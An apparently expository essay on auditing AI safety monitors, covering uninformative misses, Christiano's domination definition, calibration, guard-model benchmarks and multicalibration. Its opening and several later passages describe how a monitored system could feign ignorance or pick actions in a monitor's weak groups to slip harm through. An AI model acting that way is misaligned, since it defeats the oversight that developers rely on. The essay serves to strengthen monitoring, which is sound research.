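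The monitored system is the most demanding of the three observers, because it can draw on its own reasoning and plans and may know that it is doing harm. It may also be impossible to find out how much it can predict. Mahran explains that a system that can tell apart all the inputs its evaluator can, and more, can hide this ability if it knows which inputs look alike to the evaluator. It can respond to those inputs as if they looked alike to itself too, so that it behaves exactly like a system that really cannot distinguish them. A system that can tell fewer inputs apart cannot pretend to distinguish more, because it must give the same answer to any two inputs that look alike to it.

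Asking the system to predict the monitor's misses cannot establish that the guarantee holds. If the system predicts them, the guarantee fails, but if it doesn't, the developer learns something only by assuming that it tried. A test can expose a system that claims to see a distinction it cannot see, but no test of behaviour can refute a false claim of ignorance. Mahran's proof establishes that suitable answers exist for a system feigning ignorance, not that any particular system can compute them. A real system might misjudge its evaluator and give inconsistent answers, but these would be evidence of concealment only to someone who knew how an honest system would answer.

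### Christiano's definition of domination

Alignment researchers arrived at a similar condition by asking how people could supervise an AI system that knows things they don't. Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, defines when one set of beliefs "dominates" another. The definition involves three sets of beliefs, each of which assigns an expected value to any quantity. For a monitor, E₁ would hold the monitor's beliefs, E₂ those of the monitored system and E those of a third party who judges between them. E₁ dominates E₂, according to E, if

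E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. X could be harm, with 1 for harm and 0 for none, so that its expected value is a probability. Φ is any fact about the two sets of beliefs that the judge might learn. "Nice" means roughly that the fact is simple to state and that someone could confirm it by checking finitely many beliefs to finite precision.

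Suppose the judge learns that the monitor assigns harm a probability of about 0.1% and the system assigns it about 40%. The right-hand side of the equation is then about 0.1%, so the judge's probability must also be about 0.1%. Under the judge's beliefs, the monitor's score is then both sufficient, because the system's estimate adds no information once the judge knows the score, and calibrated, because the judge's probability matches the score.

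Christiano uses a judge rather than requiring the monitor's belief about every quantity to be more accurate than the system's. That requirement is unattainable because even learning a true fact makes some beliefs less accurate. For example, a monitor that learns that an action deletes files should raise its probability of harm, but if this deletion turns out to be harmless, its earlier estimate was more accurate. A judge who doesn't yet know the outcome could still side with the better-informed monitor every time.

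A system might also conceal what it believes. Christiano therefore considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a computation, such as inferring a chess program's beliefs from its moves. A question-answering system is "ascription universal" if, for every computation, its answers dominate any beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to that computation. Some computation will always be too sophisticated for a fixed overseer, so the overseer may grow with the computation it oversees. The definition's largest gap is that Christiano leaves "reasonable" informal, though the main idea is that the procedure for ascribing beliefs must not do the difficult reasoning itself.

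In the comments, Wei Dai asked what it means to expect a system not to succeed in tricking such an overseer, and whether it means a probability above one half. Christiano replied that if the system is up to something the overseer can't detect, this is not evidence that something bad is about to happen. He called this "much stronger than a fixed probability of failure". It is stronger in that the system gains no advantage from what it knows, but it doesn't limit how often things go wrong.

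Another comment identified a difficulty with the formula. Let X be a random number that only the judge knows. The monitor cannot know it, so the equation fails, however well the monitor understands the system. The comment suggested this condition instead:

E[X | E₁[X]] = E[X | E₁[X], Φ(E₁, E₂)]

The new condition requires only sufficiency, meaning that nothing else about the two sets of beliefs should improve on the monitor's estimate. The estimate no longer has to be correct. Christiano agreed that the original definition requires the monitor to know every fact the judge knows, and he wanted to drop this requirement, but he showed that the new condition doesn't remove it. His counterexample is abstract, but a concrete version might involve two files, one of them dangerous. The monitor and the system know which file is dangerous, but only the judge knows which one an agent will open. The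 monitor puts the probability of harm at 50%. If the judge learns which file the monitor considers dangerous, he can work out whether harm will occur, so the new condition fails even though the system knows nothing that the monitor doesn't.

Real monitors can have this problem when they give written reasons with their scores. An observer who combines those reasons with private knowledge may be able to predict harm better than the score does. A guarantee should therefore specify whether the observer sees the score alone or everything the monitor writes.

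### Neither guarantee implies the other

Monitors A and B both keep the harm rate among passed actions below 0.05%, but only monitor B's misses are uninformative. Two more hypothetical monitors, C and D, each work in a setting where 30% of actions are harmful. Both give every action a score of 30% and flag nothing. In monitor C's setting, harm follows no pattern that the observers can detect. In monitor D's setting, half of the actions are shell commands (direct instructions to a computer's operating system), and 60% of those are harmful. None of the other actions are harmful.

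| Harm rate among passed actions | Misses uninformative | Misses predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | Monitor B: 0.02% in every recognisable group | Monitor A: 0.005% overall, 10% in its weak group |
| Above 0.05% | Monitor C: 30% in every recognisable group | Monitor D: 30% overall, 60% for shell commands |

Monitor C meets the uninformative-miss guarantee perfectly but is useless as a filter. Its one merit is that an agent that chooses its own actions still does harm only 30% of the time, as the score indicates. A developer who reads the scores would know not to deploy that agent. Monitor D gives the same scores, but an agent that runs only shell commands does harm 60% of the time. Monitor D is easier to fix, though, because the developer can block shell commands, whereas no rule based on what the observers know would improve monitor C.

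A low harm rate limits how predictable misses can be, but only in large groups. If a fraction r of passed actions is harmful, a group that makes up a fraction q of passed actions can have a harm rate of at most r/q. A group containing half of the passed actions can therefore have at most twice the average harm rate. Monitor A's weak group makes up only one in 2,000 passed actions, and its harm rate is 2,000 times the average, the most the bound allows. The bound rules out predictable misses altogether only when no passed action is harmful.

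Even when misses are uninformative, miss rates can differ between types of action. Consider a monitor with correct scores that flags actions at 1% or above. It scores 1,000 deletions at 50% and another 1,000 at 0.5%, and misses 5 of the 505 harmful ones, or about 1%. It also scores 10 file reads at 50% and 1,000 at 0.5%, and misses 5 of the 10 harmful ones, or half. The miss rates differ fiftyfold, although reads and deletions with the same score are equally likely to be harmful. Fairness researchers call equal error rates across groups "separation". Liu and colleagues cite proofs that separation is incompatible with calibration within every group, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or equal base rates. When types of action have different base rates, a developer will therefore usually have to choose between the two properties.

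### Approximate versions

Real scores are never exactly sufficient, so a usable guarantee needs a tolerance. Liu and colleagues define the sufficiency gap as the average distance between two predictions of harm, one from the score alone and one from the score and the observer's information:

gap = E[ |P(Y = 1 | S) − P(Y = 1 | S, Z)| ]

For monitor A, the gap averages about 0.01 percentage points over all actions but is 10 percentage points within the weak group. The average hides the problem because only one action in 2,000 is in that group. Benger and Ligett acknowledge the same weakness in their information measures, to which small groups contribute little. The alternative is to bound the worst gap in any group, but they warn that giving too much weight to rare cases can distort the training of a predictor. The worst group matters more than the average when an agent can choose its actions.

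Ordinary training reduces the average gap. Liu and colleagues measure a score's excess loss, which is how much its loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor with both the monitor's input and the observer's information. For squared error, they prove that the average gap is at most four times the square root of the excess loss. Training for accuracy therefore pushes a score towards sufficiency even when sufficiency is not an explicit goal. For a single group, however, the limit is twice the square root of the excess loss divided by the group's share of cases. If monitor A scores each action at the overall harm rate for its decision, its excess loss over a predictor that also knows the group is only about five in a million, yet the theorem still allows a gap of 20 percentage points in the weak group.

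Liu and colleagues construct a case in which scores trained on n examples have, with substantial probability, a gap of at least the order of 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data reduces this lower bound only tenfold.

If harm depends on something the observer knows and the monitor's input does not fully reveal, the excess loss can stay large no matter how much data or training the monitor gets. Benger and Ligett prove that exact sufficiency may then be impossible for any score computed from that input. For example, a monitor that sees a command but not who sent it may be unable to produce a sufficient score against an agent that knows the sender's identity.

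## Calibration of a monitor's harm scores

A monitor that halves every correct score still has sufficient scores, but anyone who takes them at face value will underestimate the risk. Calibration is the requirement that the numbers themselves be right. For every score v that the monitor gives,

P(Y = 1 | S = v) = v

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) groups days by the forecast chance of rain and plots the share of days in each group on which it rained against the forecast. The forecaster is well calibrated if the plot follows the diagonal. Dawid proved that forecasters whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must be certain that they will turn out to be calibrated, and found this paradoxical because real forecasters often aren't. If calibration fails, something the forecaster was sure of did not happen, so *On Individual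 Risk* (2014) calls overall calibration a minimal "sanity check", though passing it proves much less than failing it.

### What calibration rules out

Calibration protects people who see only the monitor's score. Suppose that reviewing an action costs a developer $1 and letting a harmful one through costs $1,000. If the scores are calibrated, a review is worth its cost whenever the score is above 0.1%. Gopalan and Hu prove that, whatever the costs, treating a calibrated score as the true probability of harm does at least as well as any other rule based on the score alone. Conversely, if treating the scores as true probabilities is the best rule for every possible decision, the monitor is calibrated.

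The rule stops working if the scores are halved. An action with a 0.16% probability of harm would then score 0.08%, so the developer would skip the review and lose 60 cents on average each time.

An observer who sees more than a calibrated monitor's score may still predict its misses better than the score alone allows. Monitor A is perfectly calibrated if it scores the actions it flags at 100% and those it passes at 0.005%, but anyone who can recognise its weak group can still predict its misses. Calibration is therefore the uninformative-miss guarantee against the weakest possible observer, who sees only the score, and it also requires the scores to be correct.

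### What calibration permits

A monitor that scores every action at the base rate of harm is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its scores don't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Foster and Hart (2022) illustrate this in *Calibeating* with two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. Both are calibrated, though one forecasts 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while the other forecasts 50% every day.

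Calibration does not require knowledge of the subject. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who learns each day's outcome can guarantee calibration in the long run by choosing forecasts partly at random. The theorem holds even when an adversary controls the outcomes, so it would also cover an agent that picks its actions to make the monitor miscalibrated. But a monitor that relied only on such a procedure would be calibrated without having learned anything about which actions are dangerous.

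What the second forecaster lacks is discrimination, the ability to give different scores to harmful and harmless cases. The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between score and outcome, E[(S − Y)²], and lower is better. Take all the actions with score v, and let h be the share of them that are harmful. Their average squared difference is

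h(1 − v)² + (1 − h)v² = h(1 − h) + (v − h)²

The last term is the squared calibration error at that score. The term before it measures how mixed the outcomes are among actions that the monitor scored alike. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, shows how averaging over all scores and splitting the mixed-outcome term in two gives a three-part formula:

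Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, and no monitor can change it. Resolution is the variance of h across scores, and it measures discrimination. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the formula to every scoring rule under which forecasters get their best average score only by reporting the probabilities they believe.

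A monitor that always gives the base rate has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this score as the benchmark that a useful forecast must beat. When one action in a thousand is harmful, the benchmark is 0.000999, so a monitor with a nearly perfect Brier score may still be unable to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. With calibrated scores, monitor A gets 0.00005 and monitor B gets 0.0002. Both are well below the benchmark, and A has the better score even though its misses are predictable and B's are not. The Brier score measures discrimination as well as calibration, but it does not test whether the misses follow a pattern.

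Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. If 40% of the actions scored 70% are harmful, the developer can relabel that score as 40%. Foster and Hart show that such relabelling removes the calibration error and leaves discrimination unchanged. It cannot separate a harmful action from a harmless one with the same score. They also prove that relabelling works as scores arrive. Replacing each score with the harm rate so far among earlier actions with the same score lowers the long-run Brier score by the whole calibration error, even against an adversary. This requires knowing whether each past action was harmful, which developers often do not know for actions that passed the monitor.

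### The conflict with equal error rates

When base rates differ, calibration within every group conflicts with equal error rates, unless the monitor is perfect.

The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Critics of the investigation replied that a given rating meant about the same risk for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that if a rating means the same risk for two groups that reoffend at different rates, the tool's error rates must differ between them. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

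The proof is a counting argument. Among N actions of one kind, the base rate is p, the miss rate is m and the false-alarm rate is f. The monitor's precision, r, is the share of flagged actions that are harmful.

1. The monitor flags Np(1 − m) harmful actions and N(1 − p)f harmless ones.
2. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − r)/r harmless flagged actions for each harmful one.
3. So N(1 − p)f = Np(1 − m) × (1 − r)/r.

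Dividing by N(1 − p) gives Chouldechova's identity:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × (1 − m)

If two kinds of action have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ. Suppose 1% of file reads and 10% of shell commands are harmful, and the monitor has a precision of 50% and a miss rate of 10% on both. At 50% precision, the monitor stops one harmless action for every harmful one it stops, so the false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 1/99, or about 0.9%, for reads and 0.9 × 1/9, or 10%, for shell commands. The monitor therefore stops harmless shell commands eleven times as often as harmless reads.

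Misses also remain predictable when precision and miss rates are equal. The table compares this case with one in which passed shell commands are as safe as passed reads.

| Per 10,000 actions | File reads | Shell commands, same miss rate as reads | Shell commands, same harm rate after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 180 | 1,800 | 1,984 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% | 50% |
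| Missed | 10 | 100 | 8 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% | 0.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.9% | 10% | 11% |
| Harm among passed actions | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

If the monitor's miss rates for harmful shell commands and harmful reads are equal, a shell command that passes is twelve times as likely to be harmful as a read that passes, and an agent could exploit this difference. To remove the difference, the monitor must miss a much smaller share of harmful shell commands than of harmful reads.

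Chouldechova's identity concerns a single threshold. A related theorem, which she credits to Kleinberg and colleagues, concerns the scores themselves. Let a be the average score of harmful actions in a group and b the average score of harmless ones. If the monitor is calibrated within the group, the group's average score equals its base rate, so p = pa + (1 − p)b, which rearranges to

p = b/(1 − a + b)

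Two groups with the same a and b must then have the same base rate, unless the monitor is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). In that case the formula becomes 0/0, so any base rate is possible.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a score and the harm rate among actions with that score:

ECE = E[ |P(Y = 1 | S) − S| ]

Gopalan and Hu relate expected calibration error (ECE) to decisions. If a decision's payoff always lies between 0 and 1, a person who trusts the scores loses on average at most twice the ECE compared with a person who uses the best decision rule based on the same scores. For some decisions, the loss is at least the square of the ECE.

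Expected calibration error (ECE) is hard to estimate because a monitor may give almost every action a slightly different score, so too few actions share any one score to compute a harm rate for it. Gopalan and Hu report that the number of labelled cases needed can grow with the square root of the number of possible cases. If a monitor might have to score any of a trillion different actions, estimating its ECE could take on the order of a million labels.

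Auditors therefore sort scores into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average score in each bin with its harm rate. The result can depend heavily on the choice of bins. In an example adapted from Gopalan and Hu, half of all actions are harmful and a monitor scores every action at 50%, so its ECE is zero. If the monitor instead scores the harmful actions at 50.1% and the harmless ones at 49.9%, its ECE jumps to 49.9 percentage points, because every action scored 50.1% is harmful and no action scored 49.9% is. An auditor using two equal bins would find all of this error because the boundary at 50% separates the two scores, but an auditor using three would find none because both scores fall in the middle bin.

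Small bins can also make a well-calibrated monitor look miscalibrated. If a bin holds ten actions scored at 50%, even a perfectly calibrated monitor will show an average gap of about 12 points between the score and the observed share of harmful actions. This gap is due to chance, just as ten tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly five heads.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes a steadier measure, the smallest average change to the scores needed to make them perfectly calibrated. In the example, moving every score by 0.1 points restores calibration, so the distance is at most 0.1 points. But *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) explains that an auditor who has only scores and outcomes cannot be guaranteed an estimate of this distance closer than a quadratic factor. Roughly, data compatible with a distance of 1% may also be compatible with one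 of 10%.

The best available substitute is the smooth calibration error. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) defines it as the largest value of E[σ(S)(S − Y)] over all weightings σ that change no faster than the score. The formula would give the ECE if σ had no such limit. Because of the limit, the weights at 49.9% and 50.1% must be nearly equal, so the errors at the two scores almost cancel and the result is about 0.05 points. Gopalan and Hu list this error among the measures that an auditor can estimate efficiently.

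An auditor can check calibration at a single score with a simpler test whose sample size is easy to calculate. If the monitor is calibrated, the harm rate among 1,000 random actions scored at 30% will be within about 3 percentage points of 30% in 95% of samples. A larger gap is evidence of miscalibration at that score.

### How well calibrated are current guards?

Guards are language models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested four guards and six general-purpose models on seven safety benchmarks, using about 200 items from each benchmark, half of them harmful. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards on seven datasets. They had not used any of these datasets to train their own guard, LLaDA-Guard. Three guards appear in both studies.

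| Guard | Miss rate in Hu | False-alarm rate in Hu | ECE in Hu | ECE in Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% | 15.5 points | 9.5 points |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% | 9.2 points | 10.9 points |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% | 17.8 points | 11.9 points |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% | 7.6 points | not tested |

WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage in Hu's test because their training data overlapped with two of the benchmarks. The differences between the last two columns show how much the result depends on the test data. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard 8B's ECE averaged 13.8 points but ranged from 3.2 on one dataset to 26.9 on another.

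Both studies also found that better-calibrated models were not always better at detecting harm. Of the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7 points, but missed 54% of harmful items, more than any other. In the study by Lek and colleagues, Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking unsafe items above safe ones but was worse calibrated than Llama Guard 3. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE, 8.75 points, and ranked items nearly as well as Qwen3Guard.

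Hu then recalibrated the general-purpose models by temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds of harm by a constant. This cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. All the constants were above 1, so the models had been overconfident. For Qwen2.5-32B the constant was 5.9, which raises a harm score of 0.1% to 24%. Scaling never moves a score across 50%, so a monitor with that threshold makes the same decisions as before and misses the same harmful cases.

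The corrected scores are calibrated to a test set in which half the items are harmful. If only one action in a thousand is harmful in real use, and harmful and harmless actions otherwise resemble those in the test, the odds of harm fall by a factor of 999, and a corrected score of 24% should be about 0.03%. A developer who used the benchmark's correction unchanged would overestimate this risk several hundredfold.

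Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, set a harder task. After a model has produced only ten tokens (words or pieces of words), the guard must estimate the probability that the finished response will be unsafe. The researchers estimated the true probability by sampling 16 continuations and having a judge model classify them. On one dataset, with Qwen3-8B as the monitored model, the ECE was 2.5 points for ProbGuard, 9.8 for the best existing guard and 42.0 for Llama Guard 3. The comparison favours ProbGuard because the researchers trained it on estimates made in the same way, whereas Llama Guard 3 classifies finished responses.

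### Low scores, where the misses are

We can infer almost nothing about the scores of the actions that pass from an average calibration error. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that scores every action at zero misses all the harm, but its ECE is only 0.1 points, far below that of any guard in the table.

More generally, if a share q of actions receives low scores, an ECE of e allows the harm rate among them to exceed their average score by up to e/q. When nearly all actions score low, LLaDA-Guard's ECE of 8.75 points would allow an excess of almost 9 points, about ninety times a base rate of 0.1%. The relative error can be large even when the ECE is tiny. If monitor B scored its passed actions at 0.001% when 0.02% of them were harmful, its ECE could be under 0.02 points, but a developer who added up the scores would expect one miss in 99,920 passed actions instead of the actual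 20.

The way researchers compute ECE for guards makes the problem worse. Hu and Lek and colleagues measure confidence in the chosen label, so a harm score of 5% counts as 95% confidence in "safe" and shares a bin with harm scores of 95%. Suppose a guard scores 100 actions at 5% and another 100 at 95%, and that 10 of the first group and all of the second are harmful. The guard is right 95% of the time in that bin, so the measured error is zero, even though actions scored 5% are harmful twice as often as they should be. Huang and colleagues use the harm score itself, but on one dataset their judge wrongly called 5.8% of safe responses unsafe. Labels with that many errors can't be used to check whether a score of 0.1% is correct.

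Log loss, which Lek and colleagues also report, is more sensitive to confident mistakes than the Brier score. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the monitor gave to what happened. A harmful action adds about 6.9 to the total if its score was 0.1% and 11.5 if it was 0.001%, while its contribution to the Brier score is almost the same in both cases. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 9B have similar Brier scores, 0.127 and 0.119, but their average log losses are 1.69 and 0.40, which suggests that Llama Guard 4 makes more of its mistakes with extreme confidence. Log loss does not show whether those mistakes are misses or false alarms.

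An auditor can check calibration directly by labeling actions that scored low. If the monitor is calibrated, about 10 of 10,000 random actions scored at 0.1% should be harmful, and the chance of finding 16 or more is just under 5%. An auditor who rejects calibration at 16 or more would detect a true harm rate of 0.2% about 84% of the time. For actions scored at 0.01%, the same test requires 100,000 labels.

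## Calibration across many groups at once

A monitor can be calibrated at every score and still underestimate the risk of a group of actions within one score. Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 actions at 1%, and 100 of them are harmful. The score is exactly right on average. But 1,000 of the actions touch the network, and 91 of those are harmful, a rate of 9.1%.

| | Actions | Harmful | Harm rate | Score |
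|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network actions | 1,000 | 91 | 9.1% | 1% |
| Other actions | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 1% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1% |

An agent that keeps to network actions does harm nine times as often as its scores indicate.

Real classifiers have this fault. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a toxic-comment classifier in the ordinary way. Its calibration error was 1.3 points overall but ranged from 2.9 to 13.4 points across subgroups of comments mentioning a particular identity. Giving some training examples more weight improved the ranking of comments but widened the calibration gap between groups. A third training method closed the gap only by making the classifier miscalibrated everywhere, with an overall error of 11.8 points.

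### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) set out to prevent a form of discrimination. A lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low score, which might be calibrated for the community as a whole but would lead the lender to turn away creditworthy members. The remedy is to require accuracy in many groups at once, including overlapping groups and groups within groups. For a monitor, one group might be actions that use the network, and another might be actions that new accounts take at night.

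Multiaccuracy requires the average score in every group g of a stated collection to equal the group's harm rate:

E[S | g] = P(Y = 1 | g)

Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated inside every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = v, g) = v

for every score v that members of the group receive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow an error of up to α in each equation. They also let multicalibration fail for a fraction α of each group, because some scores go to too few members for anyone to check.

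The monitor in the table violates both conditions. To see how they differ, suppose that it also scores 2,000 other actions at 20%.

| | Harmful, of those scored 1% | Harmful, of those scored 20% | Average score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network actions | 91 of 1,000 | 119 of 1,000 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Other actions | 9 of 9,000 | 281 of 1,000 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All | 100 of 10,000 | 400 of 2,000 | 4.2% | 4.2% |

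The monitor is now multiaccurate for both groups and calibrated overall. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) calls this combination calibrated multiaccuracy and places it between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. The network actions that score 1% are still as dangerous as before. Their scores are too low and those of the other network actions are too high, so the errors cancel in the group's average. The actions a monitor misses are those with low scores, so a developer who cares about misses needs multicalibration.

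### Finding and correcting a violated group

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that turns any set of scores into multicalibrated ones:

1. Choose the groups and divide the range of scores into narrow bands.
2. For each group and band, compare the average score with the harm rate, skipping combinations that contain too few actions.
3. If the two differ by more than α, add the difference to the score of every action in that combination.
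4. Repeat until no combination is off by more than α.
5. Give all the actions in each band their average score.

In the first table, the network actions have the largest gap, 9.1% − 1% = 8.1 percentage points, so the first correction raises their score to 9.1%. The other 9,000 actions still score 1%, but 0.1% of them are harmful, so the monitor is now miscalibrated at that score. A second correction lowers their score to 0.1%, and both groups are then calibrated.

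At a 5% threshold, the original monitor would have missed all 100 harmful actions. The corrected monitor flags the network actions, catching 91 of the harmful ones with 909 false alarms. Lowering the original monitor's threshold to 1% instead would have flagged all 10,000 actions.

Because a correction for one group can spoil another, the process might seem able to go round in circles. Squared error shows that it cannot. Take m actions with the same score v, of which a fraction h are harmful. By the formula behind the Brier score, their total squared error is

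m × [h(1 − h) + (v − h)²]

Changing the score to h removes the last term, so the total falls by m(v − h)². In the example, the squared error starts at 99. The first correction reduces it by 1,000 × 0.081² = 6.561 and the second by 9,000 × 0.009² = 0.729, which leaves 91.71.

Suppose the algorithm corrects only combinations that contain at least a fraction β of all actions. Each correction lowers the average squared error by at least βα². This average starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, so the algorithm stops after at most 1/(βα²) corrections. With β at 1% and α at one percentage point, the limit is a million corrections. In this example the average starts at only 0.0099, which lowers the limit to 9,900. The algorithm needed two corrections.

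This argument assumes exact harm rates, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that accurate enough estimates also work. If every group contains at least a fraction γ of all actions, the number of corrections grows at most in proportion to 1/(α²γ) for multiaccuracy and 1/(α⁴γ) for multicalibration with bands of width α.

The result is the original monitor followed by a list of rules, each adjusting the scores of actions in one group and score band. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), the squared error only falls with these adjustments, but the predictor becomes more complex. By contrast, a developer may have to make the scores less accurate to equalize error rates across groups.

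### Why the search needs a learner

The second step checks every group, which is easy for a hundred groups. But if a log records 1,000 yes-or-no features of each action, and every set of four features defines a group, there are more than 41 billion groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues studied when this step can be done without checking each group separately, and found that the problem is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which computer scientists already knew.

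A weak agnostic learner receives cases with labels between −1 and 1. A group's correlation with the labels is the average, over all cases, of the label multiplied by +1 for members and −1 for non-members. If some group in the collection has a correlation of at least ρ, the learner must return a rule with a correlation of at least τ, which may be smaller than ρ. The rule need not come from the collection. The learning is "weak" because a slight correlation is enough, and "agnostic" because no group has to explain the labels fully.

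To look for a violation at score v, an auditor first makes sure the monitor is calibrated at v overall. The auditor then labels each action scored v with half the difference between its outcome and its score, and labels all other actions 0. A group that is miscalibrated at v will correlate with these labels, so the learner will return a rule that also correlates with them. Using that rule to raise some scores and lower others reduces the squared error, even if the rule matches no group on the list.

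In the network example, harmful actions get the label 0.495 and harmless ones −0.005. Because harm is rare, the network group's correlation is only 0.0081, even though its members are 91 times as likely to be harmful as other actions. If the 10,000 actions are part of a log of a million, the correlation falls to 0.000081. A learner that works well on ordinary problems could easily miss a correlation this small.

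Conversely, a fast method for producing multicalibrated predictions of any labels would also give a fast weak agnostic learner. Guessing +1 where the prediction is positive and −1 elsewhere gives a rule whose correlation is at least roughly ρ/4, unless a constant guess already does well enough. Agnostic learning is hard, and under standard cryptographic assumptions the time needed for some collections must grow as a power of the number of groups.

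An auditor who cannot check every group therefore has to train a model to predict the difference between outcome and score. If the model succeeds on fresh data, the scores are not multicalibrated. If it fails, the scores may be multicalibrated, or the model may be too weak to detect a group for which they are miscalibrated.

### Listed and unlisted groups

Multicalibration is an uninformative-miss guarantee against an observer who can tell whether an action belongs to any one listed group. Once the observer knows an action's score, knowing whether it belongs to that group doesn't help predict the outcome, and the score matches how often the outcome occurs among actions with that score.

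An observer who checks two groups at once may still learn something. In the earlier example of accounts by age and time of day, a score of 0.5% was right for new accounts, old accounts, day and night, but wrong for every combination of the two features. To cover this observer, the developer must also list the combinations as groups, and 20 yes-or-no features have about a million of them. The developer does not need to list every group, because calibration on some groups guarantees it on others. A monitor multicalibrated for two non-overlapping groups is also multicalibrated for their union. If it is multicalibrated for all actions and for network actions, it is also multicalibrated for actions that do not touch the network.

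Multicalibration gives almost no guarantee for a group that is not on the list and does not follow from it. After both corrections, the monitor scores 9,000 actions at 0.1%, and 9 of them are harmful. All 9 could be among 90 actions that edit scheduled jobs. The harm rate for those edits would then be 10%, a hundred times their score, and the monitor would pass every one. If the only groups on the list are network actions and all other actions, the monitor would still satisfy multicalibration perfectly.

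Adding groups helps, but the number of groups has to be limited. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* notes that if every case has its own group, only the true probabilities are multicalibrated.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a related difficulty, in which an auditor waits for the outcomes and then produces a group that did better than its scores. The developer may have overlooked something, or the group's members may have been lucky. The researchers therefore consider only groups that a computation of limited size could have identified from the data available beforehand. Raising the limit includes more groups and protects against more capable observers, but makes violations harder to find.

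### How many labelled cases

For multiaccuracy, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of labelled cases needed grows roughly as

log(number of groups) / (α²γ)

where γ is again the share of cases in the smallest group. Halving the tolerance quadruples the requirement, and halving the smallest group doubles it. Extra groups are cheap because only their logarithm counts.

Multicalibration needs more data because each correction changes which actions share a score. The algorithm chooses later comparisons based on earlier results from the same sample, so it can fit chance patterns in that sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with a technique from privacy research that adds noise and reveals a harm rate only when the current score is clearly wrong. Their bound on the data needed then grows as 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), so halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45.

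Later work has lowered the data requirement. According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), the minimum data needed for ordinary multicalibration grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving that error takes about eight times as much data. The error is averaged over scores, so individual scores can exceed it. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a minimum data requirement that applies even to small collections of groups.

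Low scores take many labels to check because the tolerance has to be smaller than the score. At a score of 0.1%, a tolerance of one point would permit a harm rate of 1.1%, eleven times the score. As the previous section showed, an auditor needs about 10,000 labels to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% with reasonable reliability. If a group contains 1% of the actions with that score, the auditor must label 10,000 actions from the group, or about a million if they are drawn at random from all actions with that score. At a score of 0.01%, both figures are ten times as high. To check 1,000 groups with the same overall risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs a little over three times as many labels in each group.

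Some versions of multicalibration avoid this problem by allowing larger errors in small groups. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) permits each group a squared error of up to α divided by the group's share of cases. One of its algorithms uses an α of 0.05, so any group with less than 5% of the cases passes automatically, since a squared error cannot exceed 1. Monitor A's weak group, with one action in 2,000, would never trigger a correction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead measure the error relative to the size of the group and score band, so that errors spread across many small categories are still detected.

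### When the correction helps

Ordinary training sometimes makes the correction unnecessary. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 hand-picked groups, and compared the calibration error in the worst group. On the tabular data, correction did not significantly improve simple neural networks. On one medical dataset, the 2017 algorithm raised such a network's worst-group error from 8.6 points to 10.4. It reduced the error of naive Bayes, a cruder method, from 28.7 points to 10.4, but isotonic regression, which adjusts scores without using group membership, reduced it to 12.2.

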